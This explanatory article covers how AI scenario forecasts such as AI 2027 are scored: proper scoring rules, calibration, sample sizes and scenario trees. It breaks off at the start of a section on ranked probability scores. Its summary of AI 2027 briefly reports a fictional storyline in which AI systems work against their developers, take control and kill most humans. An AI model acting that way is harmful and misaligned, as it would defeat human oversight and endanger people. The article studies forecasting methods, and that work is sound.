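# How scenario forecasts about AI are scored and checked against what happens

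## What is a scenario forecast, and what would make one right?

A scenario forecast is a dated description of how events will unfold, which its authors offer as a prediction and not only as an aid to planning. Forecasters who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted scenarios because their subject has many linked parts, including how capable the systems become, how fast companies build data centers, how governments respond, and whether the systems pursue the aims their developers intended. A single probability covers only one of these, while a scenario's author has to put them in order and work out how one leads to another.

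A scenario is hard to score. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained over hundreds of days given a 70% chance of rain, but the next five years of AI will happen only once. Any detailed account of them will also turn out partly right and partly wrong.

### Four forms of forecast

The simplest way to forecast when AI will take over programming is to give a single probability for a single event. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster gave a 60% chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A median date is the same kind of forecast, since it gives even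 odds that an event will happen by then. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, cite a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That date doesn't describe how the world gets there.

A narrative scenario supplies the account. Its author picks one course of events and tells it as a story, with dates.

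In a scenario tree, several stories share a beginning and split at nodes, and each branch has a probability. A path is a route from the root of the tree to an end point, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a government takes control of AI projects next year, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30% if it does and 10% if it does not. Control followed by a slowdown then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and a slowdown without control has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, so the overall chance of a slowdown is 18%.

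A simulation model computes thousands of trajectories instead of laying out a handful of branches. The AI Futures Project's simplest version has three inputs. The first is today's uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding, which the group's Daniel Kokotajlo puts at 2. The second is the time that uplift minus one takes to double, which he puts at five months. The third is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, which he puts at 20. With these estimates, uplift minus one must climb from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the wait is 15 months. The group's full model has many more inputs. Each run draws a value for every input from a range and computes a trajectory. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs that reach it by then.

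Forecasters move between these forms. The forecaster who gave the 60% above started with a simulation result of 70% and lowered it because the model seemed overconfident.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on April 3, 2025, is the best-known narrative scenario about AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and developed the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The story runs in dated chapters from mid-2025, with a panel of numerical forecasts beside the text and separate research supplements on topics such as computing power and the goals AI systems might acquire. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also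 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland summarized the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that is increasingly good at programming, and by early 2026 AI software progresses 1.5 times as fast as it would with people working alone. In early 2027 the systems can almost fully automate coding, and China steals the leading model. The AIs then improve themselves, and within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems are working against them, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to carry on.

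AI 2027 splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses ahead; by 2030 AIs with goals of their own control nearly everything, and they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design, and ends up with AIs that do what their developers intended. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They wrote the other partly to show what success would take, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which making the systems safe took longer than a few months, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. AI 2027 is therefore a tree with one branching point, and scoring it as a tree requires a probability for each branch.

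### Why the whole story is almost certain to be false

If a scenario has twenty details, each with an independent 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Even though each detail is very likely, at least one will turn out wrong about seven times in eight.

The details of a real scenario are correlated, because many will fail together if AI progress is slow and come true together if it is fast. This can lift the chance of a perfect score well above 12%, but never above 90%, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part. The figure of 12% also holds without independence if each detail has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. Few scenarios include only details that likely. Lifland recalled that the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they assigned to the AIs. If one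 of the twenty details had a 15% chance instead of 90%, the chance for the whole would fall from 12% to 2%.

People have poor intuition for this. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people can judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone when the combination fits a familiar picture. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on their work, describes a test on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher figures, although the suspension happens in every case where both events do. A good scenario is persuasive for the same reason, because each added detail makes the story easier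 to picture even though it also makes it less likely to be true.

But this is a weak objection to scenarios. Whatever happens over the next few years will also consist of details that nobody would have thought likely in advance. In the example of twenty independent details, the author can expect eighteen to come true and has about a 96% chance of getting at least sixteen. Calling the whole story "false" ignores how many details were right. Lifland described the aim as the most plausible story possible at the chosen level of detail, knowing that vaguer statements would have been safer.

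A scenario that always follows the most likely next step leaves out nearly every surprise. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. The best guess for any one month is that it will not happen, so the story never includes it. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so the scenario is probably too calm. Its events will also tend to happen too early, because surprises delay large projects more often than they hasten them. Lifland thought in hindsight that AI 2027 should perhaps have contained more strange events, but noted that critics could call any one of them absurd and would probably be right about that one.

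### The likeliest year and the middle year

The title of AI 2027 has caused more confusion than anything in the text, because readers took 2027 for the date by which its authors expected superhuman AI. It was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The mode and median differ when a distribution is skewed, and forecasts of when something will first happen usually are, because the event cannot happen in the past but could come decades after the most likely year, or never. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect.

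| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 83% |
| Later or never | 17% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 74% chance that the event comes later, and the median falls in 2029. Either measure can also change without the other. Moving four percentage points from 2029 to the last row would push the median to 2030 and leave the mode at 2027.

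When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the plot's original dates because moving it by a year would have required a lot of rewriting and they still thought 2027 was about the most likely year. In November 2025 they added a note to the front page explaining this.

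By then the misreading had spread. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, that compared the old most likely year with a newer model's output at median settings. The comparison mixes two measures and exaggerates the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than a reader counting from 2027 would conclude.

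### Planning aid or prediction?

Many people who write scenarios for a living would reject the idea of grading one. The method owes much of its standing to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack directed the planning division that developed it in the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts work while tomorrow resembles today and fail at turning points, when managers need them most. He cited five prominent American forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982; it shrank by 1.8%. He thought that hiring better forecasters would not help, and that planners should accept uncertainty and use scenarios to change what managers assume about how the world works. Shell still describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions or expectations".

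Governments use the method for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, presents five futures, from one in which progress slows to one in which it takes off, so that officials can test policies against each. Such work has little to do with prediction. To make the first set, in 2023, the team took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. Likelihood was not a criterion. The 2026 edition also explicitly leaves out likelihood, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, so no course of events could prove such a set wrong.

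The objection is sound against anyone who scores a planning aid as a prediction. It does not apply to a scenario whose authors claim accuracy for it, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did when they wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also wanted critics to publish their disagreements, so that people could judge years later who had been right. Whether a scenario should be scored as a prediction depends on what its authors claim for it, even if its form is identical to another's. In 2026 the same group published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, another long, dated narrative, but called it a recommendation and not a prediction. Events that depart from it will not count against its authors' foresight. However, they do stand behind a conditional forecast in it that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments took no decisive action.

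Wack's planners also relied on prediction. He told them to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose effects have yet to arrive. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood downstream within days. Shell concluded from its studies that the oil market would turn in sellers' favor, and the value of its scenarios depended on that being correct. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, and also ask for independent bodies to compare the predictions of influential models with what happens. Doing both makes sense because an organization could otherwise prepare thoroughly for a world that was never likely.

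### Details, speed and odds

Someone grading a scenario forecast can check whether its details happened, whether its speed was right, or whether its authors' stated odds were sound. A scenario can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Counting correct details is the most direct approach, but the result depends on which details the grader picks and how strictly the grader reads them. It also penalizes lateness heavily. If every event in a scenario happens in the right order but at 75% of the predicted speed, an event due after 24 months arrives after 32. A grader who checks each event on its due date will mark every one wrong, even though the forecast got nearly everything right except the pace.

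Speed therefore needs its own measure, the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. Kokotajlo uses it with AI 2027. He writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, he estimates the pace and adjusts his expectations to match. The check on direction has to come first, because a ratio of speeds means little if events are no longer following the scenario. The group's own *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

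Neither exercise tests whether the probabilities were good. The distribution in the table gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027. A forecaster who holds it thinks no AGI by the end of that year is more likely, but their judgment could be sound whichever happens. To tell good probabilities from bad ones, a grader needs many forecasts with probabilities, or a rival forecaster who gave different probabilities for the same events. A story alone doesn't contain probabilities, so they have to come from the branches of a tree, the runs of a model, or the distributions that authors publish beside the text.

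## How are stated probabilities scored?

One outcome cannot show whether a probability was sound, so graders score forecasts on many questions and average the results. They calculate each score with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because forecasters who know it can adjust the probabilities they state to improve their scores.

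The simplest formula is a hit rate, which counts a forecast as correct if the forecaster gave more than 50% to what happened. It ignores how confident the forecaster was. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) points out that 55% and 95% amount to the same yes-or-no prediction. A hit rate also gives forecasters no reason to state the probability they believe, since someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same score from saying 51%, 70% or 100%.

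Averaging the plain distance between the probability and the outcome is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects an average distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The same person would expect only 0.30 if they said 100%.

### The Brier score and the log score

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The two most common proper scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score.

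The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a design for a forecasting contest among AI systems, give a short proof that the rule is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

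q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's choice of p affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is always zero or negative, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

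q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but the two rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In this invented example, Ana and Ben answer five questions about AI developments in one year.

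| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Brier: Ana | Brier: Ben | Log: Ana | Log: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 90% on a certain benchmark | Yes | 95% | 70% | 0.003 | 0.090 | −0.05 | −0.36 |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | Yes | 95% | 65% | 0.003 | 0.123 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| A country starts licensing AI developers | No | 5% | 40% | 0.003 | 0.160 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| A new data center opens on schedule | No | 5% | 40% | 0.003 | 0.160 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
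| A leading developer pauses training for a month | Yes | 2% | 30% | 0.960 | 0.490 | −3.91 | −1.20 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.194** | **0.205** | **−0.82** | **−0.60** |

Ana and Ben each have four hits out of five. Ana is slightly ahead on the Brier score, and Ben is well ahead on the log score. The two scores disagree only because Ana gave a 2% chance to the pause in training, which happened. The Brier score on any one question can't be worse than 1, so four excellent answers can make up for one terrible one. If Ana had given the pause 0%, her average would have risen only to 0.202, still better than Ben's, but her log score would have been minus infinity however good her other answers were.

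The log score also reflects the probability a forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the five actual outcomes yields about 1.6% for Ana and 4.9% for Ben, so Ben gave this set of outcomes about three times the probability that Ana did. The multiplication treats the questions as unrelated, which questions drawn from a scenario seldom are. The log score suits a grader who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, those forecasts score −4.6 and −9.2, while their Brier scores are both close to 1. The Brier score is better for a grader who doesn't want one careless answer to outweigh a hundred others.

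On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, both markets gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*), but David Crowley won. A 95% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0, compared with 0.25 and −0.69 for a 50% forecast. The price may still have been reasonable, because one in twenty forecasts of 95% should fail.

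### Scoring quantities and dates

Many AI forecasts are about a number, such as a benchmark result, rather than a yes-or-no event. Forecasters usually state these as quantiles. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the result has a 90% chance of falling below.

Suppose a forecaster expects the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year to lie between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are then 44, 60 and 76. The actual score turns out to be 70.

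The quantile score, or pinball score, penalizes each quantile for its distance from the result. For the quantile at level t, the penalty per point of distance is t if the result is above the quantile and 1 − t if it is below. Here the result was above the 10% quantile and the median, so their penalties are 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 and 0.5 × 10 = 5.0. It was below the 90% quantile, so that penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The average is 2.7, and lower is better.

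These uneven rates make the rule proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the quantile they believe. Raising the stated quantile slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − t if the result is below it and reduces the penalty at a rate of t if the result is above it. If F is the forecaster's own probability that the result is below the stated quantile, the expected increase and reduction balance when F(1 − t) = (1 − F)t. This holds only when F = t, which is when the stated quantile matches the forecaster's belief.

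Graders use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score the whole distribution at once. It treats the forecast as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, one for every possible threshold, such as whether the result will be at or below 50, or at or below 51. It then adds up the answers' Brier scores along the scale. The forecaster above gave a 25% chance to a result of 50 or less, which did not happen, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.06. At a threshold of 60, the stated chance was 50%, so the score is 0.25. Summing over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 5.8 points. The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball score over all quantiles.

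The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the result, so a forecast of "60" scores 10. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly from 55 to 65 also has a median of 60 but scores 8.3, which is worse than the wider forecast because its range was too narrow. If the result had been exactly 60, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with 0.8 against 3.3 for the wider one. Dates are scored the same way, in months instead of points, but an event that hasn't happened yet has no date to put into the formula.

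### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score mixes several things together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. The grader sorts the questions into groups by stated probability, so that all the 20% forecasts go together, and compares each group's probability, p, with the share of its events that happened, f. With b for the share of all events that happened, and w for a group's share of all questions,

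Brier score = sum of w(p − f)² − sum of w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The sum of w(p − f)² is calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and real frequencies. The sum of w(f − b)² measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Statisticians often call these "reliability" and "resolution". The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty of the questions, which no forecaster can change. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical and approximate when the grader groups nearby forecasts together.

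Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 20% chance each and another 50 a 70% chance each. Five events in the first group happen and 35 in the second, so 40 of the 100 happen overall. Calibration error is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.005. Discrimination is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.155.

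Someone who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen. But their discrimination is zero, their Brier score is 0.24, and their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to prepare for. Decker (2026) makes the same point with sports in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. Giving every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but contains no information. Naming the winner with certainty and being wrong in 1% of games is slightly miscalibrated, but it gets a better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.25.

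### Skill and difficulty

A Brier score of 0.155 is hard to interpret without the score of a simple baseline forecast on the same questions. The skill score compares the two by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from 1. Against someone who always says 40%, the forecaster above has a skill of 1 − 0.155/0.24, or about 35%. Weather forecasters have long used this kind of comparison. *Evaluation System*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a contest that scores AI weather forecasts against climatology, the frequencies in 20 years of past weather. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than climatology, and a negative score is worse than climatology.

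Negative skill is common enough to check for. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) reports it in markets whose traders typically have no training in epidemiology. Li and colleagues tested six language models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On questions that settled from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A baseline that always gave the overall frequency scored about 0.216, so the Claude models' skill was 11% to 15%. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, for a skill of −8%. All six models are now old and were tested without access to search, so the results are little evidence of how well AI can forecast today.

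AI questions have no long-run record that can serve as a baseline, as climatology does for weather forecasts. Li and colleagues calculated their baseline from the outcomes of the questions they were scoring, which no forecaster could have known beforehand, and how often AI milestones arrive on time in one year may be a poor guide to the next. A market price avoids the problem because it exists before the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so a forecaster who copies the market gains nothing. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

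Comparing raw scores from different sets of questions is a common mistake. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports a Brier score of 0.025 for the market a day before settlement. It cites scores of 0.15 to 0.20 on geopolitical questions for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in tournaments, but their questions were much harder. Where only 5% of events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. The mix of topics also matters. In the study by Li and colleagues, one Claude model scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a far bigger gap than any between the overall scores of the four Claude models.

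The cleanest way to compare two forecasters is to score them only on questions that both answered. If they chose different questions, a grader can subtract from each score the average that everyone else got on that question. Suppose Carla averages 0.10 on questions where others averaged 0.05, and David averages 0.20 where others averaged 0.28. David's raw score is twice as bad as Carla's, but he did 0.08 better than others on his questions, while she did 0.05 worse than others on hers. This adjustment can mislead if only weak forecasters answered a question, because their poor scores make an easy question look hard.

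### How many questions are enough?

When forecasters have answered only a few questions, the differences between their scores are mostly luck. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, which is much smaller than the swing from one question to the next.

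A grader needs about (2.8 × s/d)² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of d, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, where s is the standard deviation of the difference in scores on a single question. In this example s is 0.092, so the grader needs about 660 questions to detect the better forecaster's advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 questions are enough to detect an advantage of 0.02 over a market, and that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

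Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities without betting money, regularly runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. In the summer 2026 contest, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' larger lead of 8.9 points in late 2024 was not statistically significant either, but their leads of 11.3, 17.7 and 20.0 points in other seasons were.

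These calculations assume that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. Questions about AI badly violate this assumption because most of them, like the details of a scenario, depend on how fast AI improves. A forecaster who expected fast progress will beat a skeptic on nearly all of them in a fast year and lose on nearly all in a slow one. Fifty such questions therefore give far less evidence of a forecaster's skill than fifty unrelated questions would.

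If the score differences on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, the questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty questions are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and a thousand to just under 5. The total cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 in this case, however many more questions about 2027 a grader writes.

Calibration also suffers when questions share a cause. Someone who gives 30% to each of twenty events that all depend on one breakthrough will see either none or all of them happen, and will look badly calibrated either way, even if 30% was exactly right. Spreading questions over several years and over topics with separate causes helps. Comparing forecasters who agree about the overall pace of AI also helps, because the shared cause then affects their scores in much the same way and largely cancels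 out of the difference.

### A million settled questions

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have now settled enough questions for a serious test of their calibration. PNAS published such a test in October 2026, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and three colleagues, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University. According to the Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), the team analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years, twelve subject areas, and horizons from a few hours to several years.

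Overall, the platforms' probabilities were well calibrated, in Murphy's terms, meaning that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to appear. Accuracy kept rising after that, mainly because participants got better at telling events that would happen from those that would not, which Murphy calls discrimination.

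The good average hides that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

The economist Alex Tabarrok was impressed by the overall match, writing "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). Decker found the attention to calibration annoying, for the reason his sports example gives. His objection applies most strongly to the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, whose abstract concluded from calibration that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people assume. Someone who only ever states the base rate is calibrated from the first day but knows nothing about any particular event. The rise in discrimination and Decker's own comparison of Brier scores are better evidence that the platforms gather real information. In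 that comparison, the markets consistently beat every rival forecast except sports betting odds.

The technology result matters most for AI. It gives some reason to think that the true chance of an AI milestone priced at 60% is lower, but it is hard to judge how much lower. The category combines AI with every other kind of technology over a decade in which AI changed enormously. Many contracts also share a cause, so the number of independent tests is well below the number of contracts. For example, a market may list a separate contract for each month in which a company might release a product. Traders could also be too optimistic about whether companies will launch products on time but too pessimistic about how capable those products will be.

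## How can a tree of scenarios be scored?

Each node of a scenario tree is a question about what will happen next if events reach that point. Graders can therefore score a tree with the same rules they use for single questions, although events will never reach most of the nodes.

Brier and log scores require numerical probabilities on the branches. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) describes a way to build trees for diplomatic crises in which analysts can use qualitative likelihoods where they have no precise probabilities. A tree with qualitative likelihoods can help organize an argument, but analysts can't calculate either score for it.

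### The score of a path

Since a path's probability is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log score of a path is the sum of the log scores at its nodes:

log P(path) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first step, p₂ is the probability of the second step given the first, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and losing one bit means having given the outcome half as much probability. (A natural log score multiplied by 1.44 gives the score in bits.)

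Suppose two forecasters, Elena and Farid, state probabilities for a tree with three steps, and all three events then happen.

| Node | Elena | Farid | Elena's score (bits) | Farid's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most programming at a leading company | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| If so, the government starts licensing large training runs | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −2.32 |
| If both, the company delays its next model | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
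| **Whole path** | **0.21** | **0.084** | **−2.25** | **−3.57** |

Elena and Farid agreed at the first and third nodes, so the whole gap of 1.32 bits comes from the second, where Elena gave the actual outcome 2.5 times as much probability as Farid did. Scoring each node separately shows that they disagreed about government and not about technology, which a single total for each story would hide.

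One node is still weak evidence of who has the better judgment. Even if Farid's 20% was exactly right, he would lose to Elena at that node one time in five. If the government had not acted, he would have led by 0.68 bits.

### Branches that history never reaches

A complete tree with three yes-or-no steps has seven nodes, with one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third. Events follow one path through the tree, so only three of the seven nodes can be checked against what happens. That share shrinks quickly as steps are added. A tree with ten steps has 1,023 nodes, of which only ten can be checked.

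In the example, nobody will learn whether Elena and Farid were right about what the government would have done if AI had not taken over programming. They could have disagreed completely about it without changing either log score. *AI 2027* has the same problem because its two endings start from one decision. At most one of them can come true, and nobody will then be able to check how accurate the other was.

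Unreached branches also weaken the incentive to be honest. Under the Brier score, someone who believes q but states p raises their expected penalty by (p − q)² on an ordinary question. A conditional question is scored only if its condition comes true, so the increase is r(p − q)², where r is the chance of reaching the node. Overstating a 70% belief as 90% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty on an ordinary question, 0.02 on a branch with a 50% chance of being reached, and 0.0008 on a branch with a 2% chance. Honesty still gives the best expected score, but on unlikely branches its advantage is tiny. A campaigner who is nearly certain that governments will regulate AI can exaggerate the danger of a world without regulation with almost no effect on their expected score. Even an honest forecaster has little reason to research a branch that will probably never count.

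A grader could give more weight to nodes that are unlikely to settle. For example, a node with a 2% chance of settling could count fifty times. Someone other than the forecasters must estimate that chance, or they could change the weights by misstating it. This weighting restores the incentive on average, but a single rare event may then decide the whole ranking. Prediction markets face a practical version of the problem. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund traders when a condition isn't met.

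Graders can at least check unreached branches for consistency. A forecaster's overall probability of an event must equal the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each condition. For example, a 2% overall chance of disaster is inconsistent with a 50% chance of a warning sign and a 10% chance of disaster after it, because that path alone has a 5% probability. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, found that an AI answering one question at a time could give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that summed to more than 100%. It also reports that it can predict an AI's accuracy, before any question settles, from how much it must change the AI's probabilities to make them consistent. However, a perfectly consistent tree can still be wrong about how the world works.

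### A condition is not a cause

People often want conditional forecasts to help them choose between policies, but these forecasts are easy to misread. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes even if electing them wouldn't harm the economy, because a bad economy would help them win and then persist.

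*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a test of AI forecasters built on a strategy game, uses the standard notation for two different probabilities. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in worlds where X happens for any reason, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the next generation of AI systems has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Governments pause development 60% of the time if the systems are dangerous and 5% of the time if they are safe. Without a pause, the chance of disaster is 30% with dangerous systems and 1% with safe ones, and a pause halves both figures. The systems are dangerous in three quarters of the cases where governments pause, so disaster happens in about 11% of cases with a pause and about 4% of cases without one. A tree that split only on whether governments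 paused would make disaster look three times as likely after a pause, although pausing halves the risk for both kinds of system.

Adding an earlier node for whether the systems are dangerous solves the problem here, because the forecaster can then compare pausing with not pausing in otherwise similar worlds. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI forecasters could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no background variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but manageable for software. The approach works only if the tree includes every important common cause, and Alexander knew of no study of how well it performs.

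### Comparing trees with different branches

Adding detail to a forecast never improves its log score. Suppose Elena also predicts that the licensing rule will come from Congress and that it will cover models whose weights anyone can download, giving each detail an 80% chance. Even though both details turn out right, her path probability falls from 0.21 to 0.13, and her score falls from −2.25 to −2.90 bits.

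For a fair comparison, the grader has to score both forecasters on the same set of outcomes. The simplest way is to add the probabilities of Elena's paths that differ only in details Farid never mentioned, which brings her back to 0.21. The grader can then credit Elena for getting those details right by scoring them separately against a baseline. She gains 0.68 bits per detail over someone who gave each an even chance.

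The actual outcome may also be one that no branch describes. If the probabilities of the named branches at a node add up to 100%, that outcome had a forecast probability of zero and the log score is minus infinity. Forecasters therefore need an "anything else" branch wherever their named outcomes don't cover every possibility. If that branch occurs, scoring stops at that node, because the later nodes no longer describe the world.

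Scoring a forecaster who did foresee the surprise is harder. Suppose both trees name two government responses, licensing and inaction, but the government nationalizes the leading company instead. Elena had 10% on "anything else". Farid had 4% on nationalization and 6% on "anything else". If the grader uses only categories that both trees contain, each forecaster gets 10%, and Farid gets no extra credit for naming nationalization. If the grader uses the narrower category, Elena needs a probability that she never stated. One solution is to divide leftover probability evenly over a list of possibilities, which must be fixed before the outcome is known because its length determines Elena's score. With five items on the list, she would have 2% on nationalization, and her score would be one bit worse than Farid's.

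### Scoring the end points

A grader can also ignore the nodes and treat the tree as one question whose possible answers are the end points. This does not change the log score, but the Brier score becomes the sum of the squared errors over all the end points and ranges from 0 to 2.

If the end points have a natural order, such as dates, the ranked probability score gives partial credit for near misses. It applies the idea of the CRPS to a short list of categories by adding up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. In this invented example, three forecasters predict when a milestone will arrive, and it arrives in 2028.

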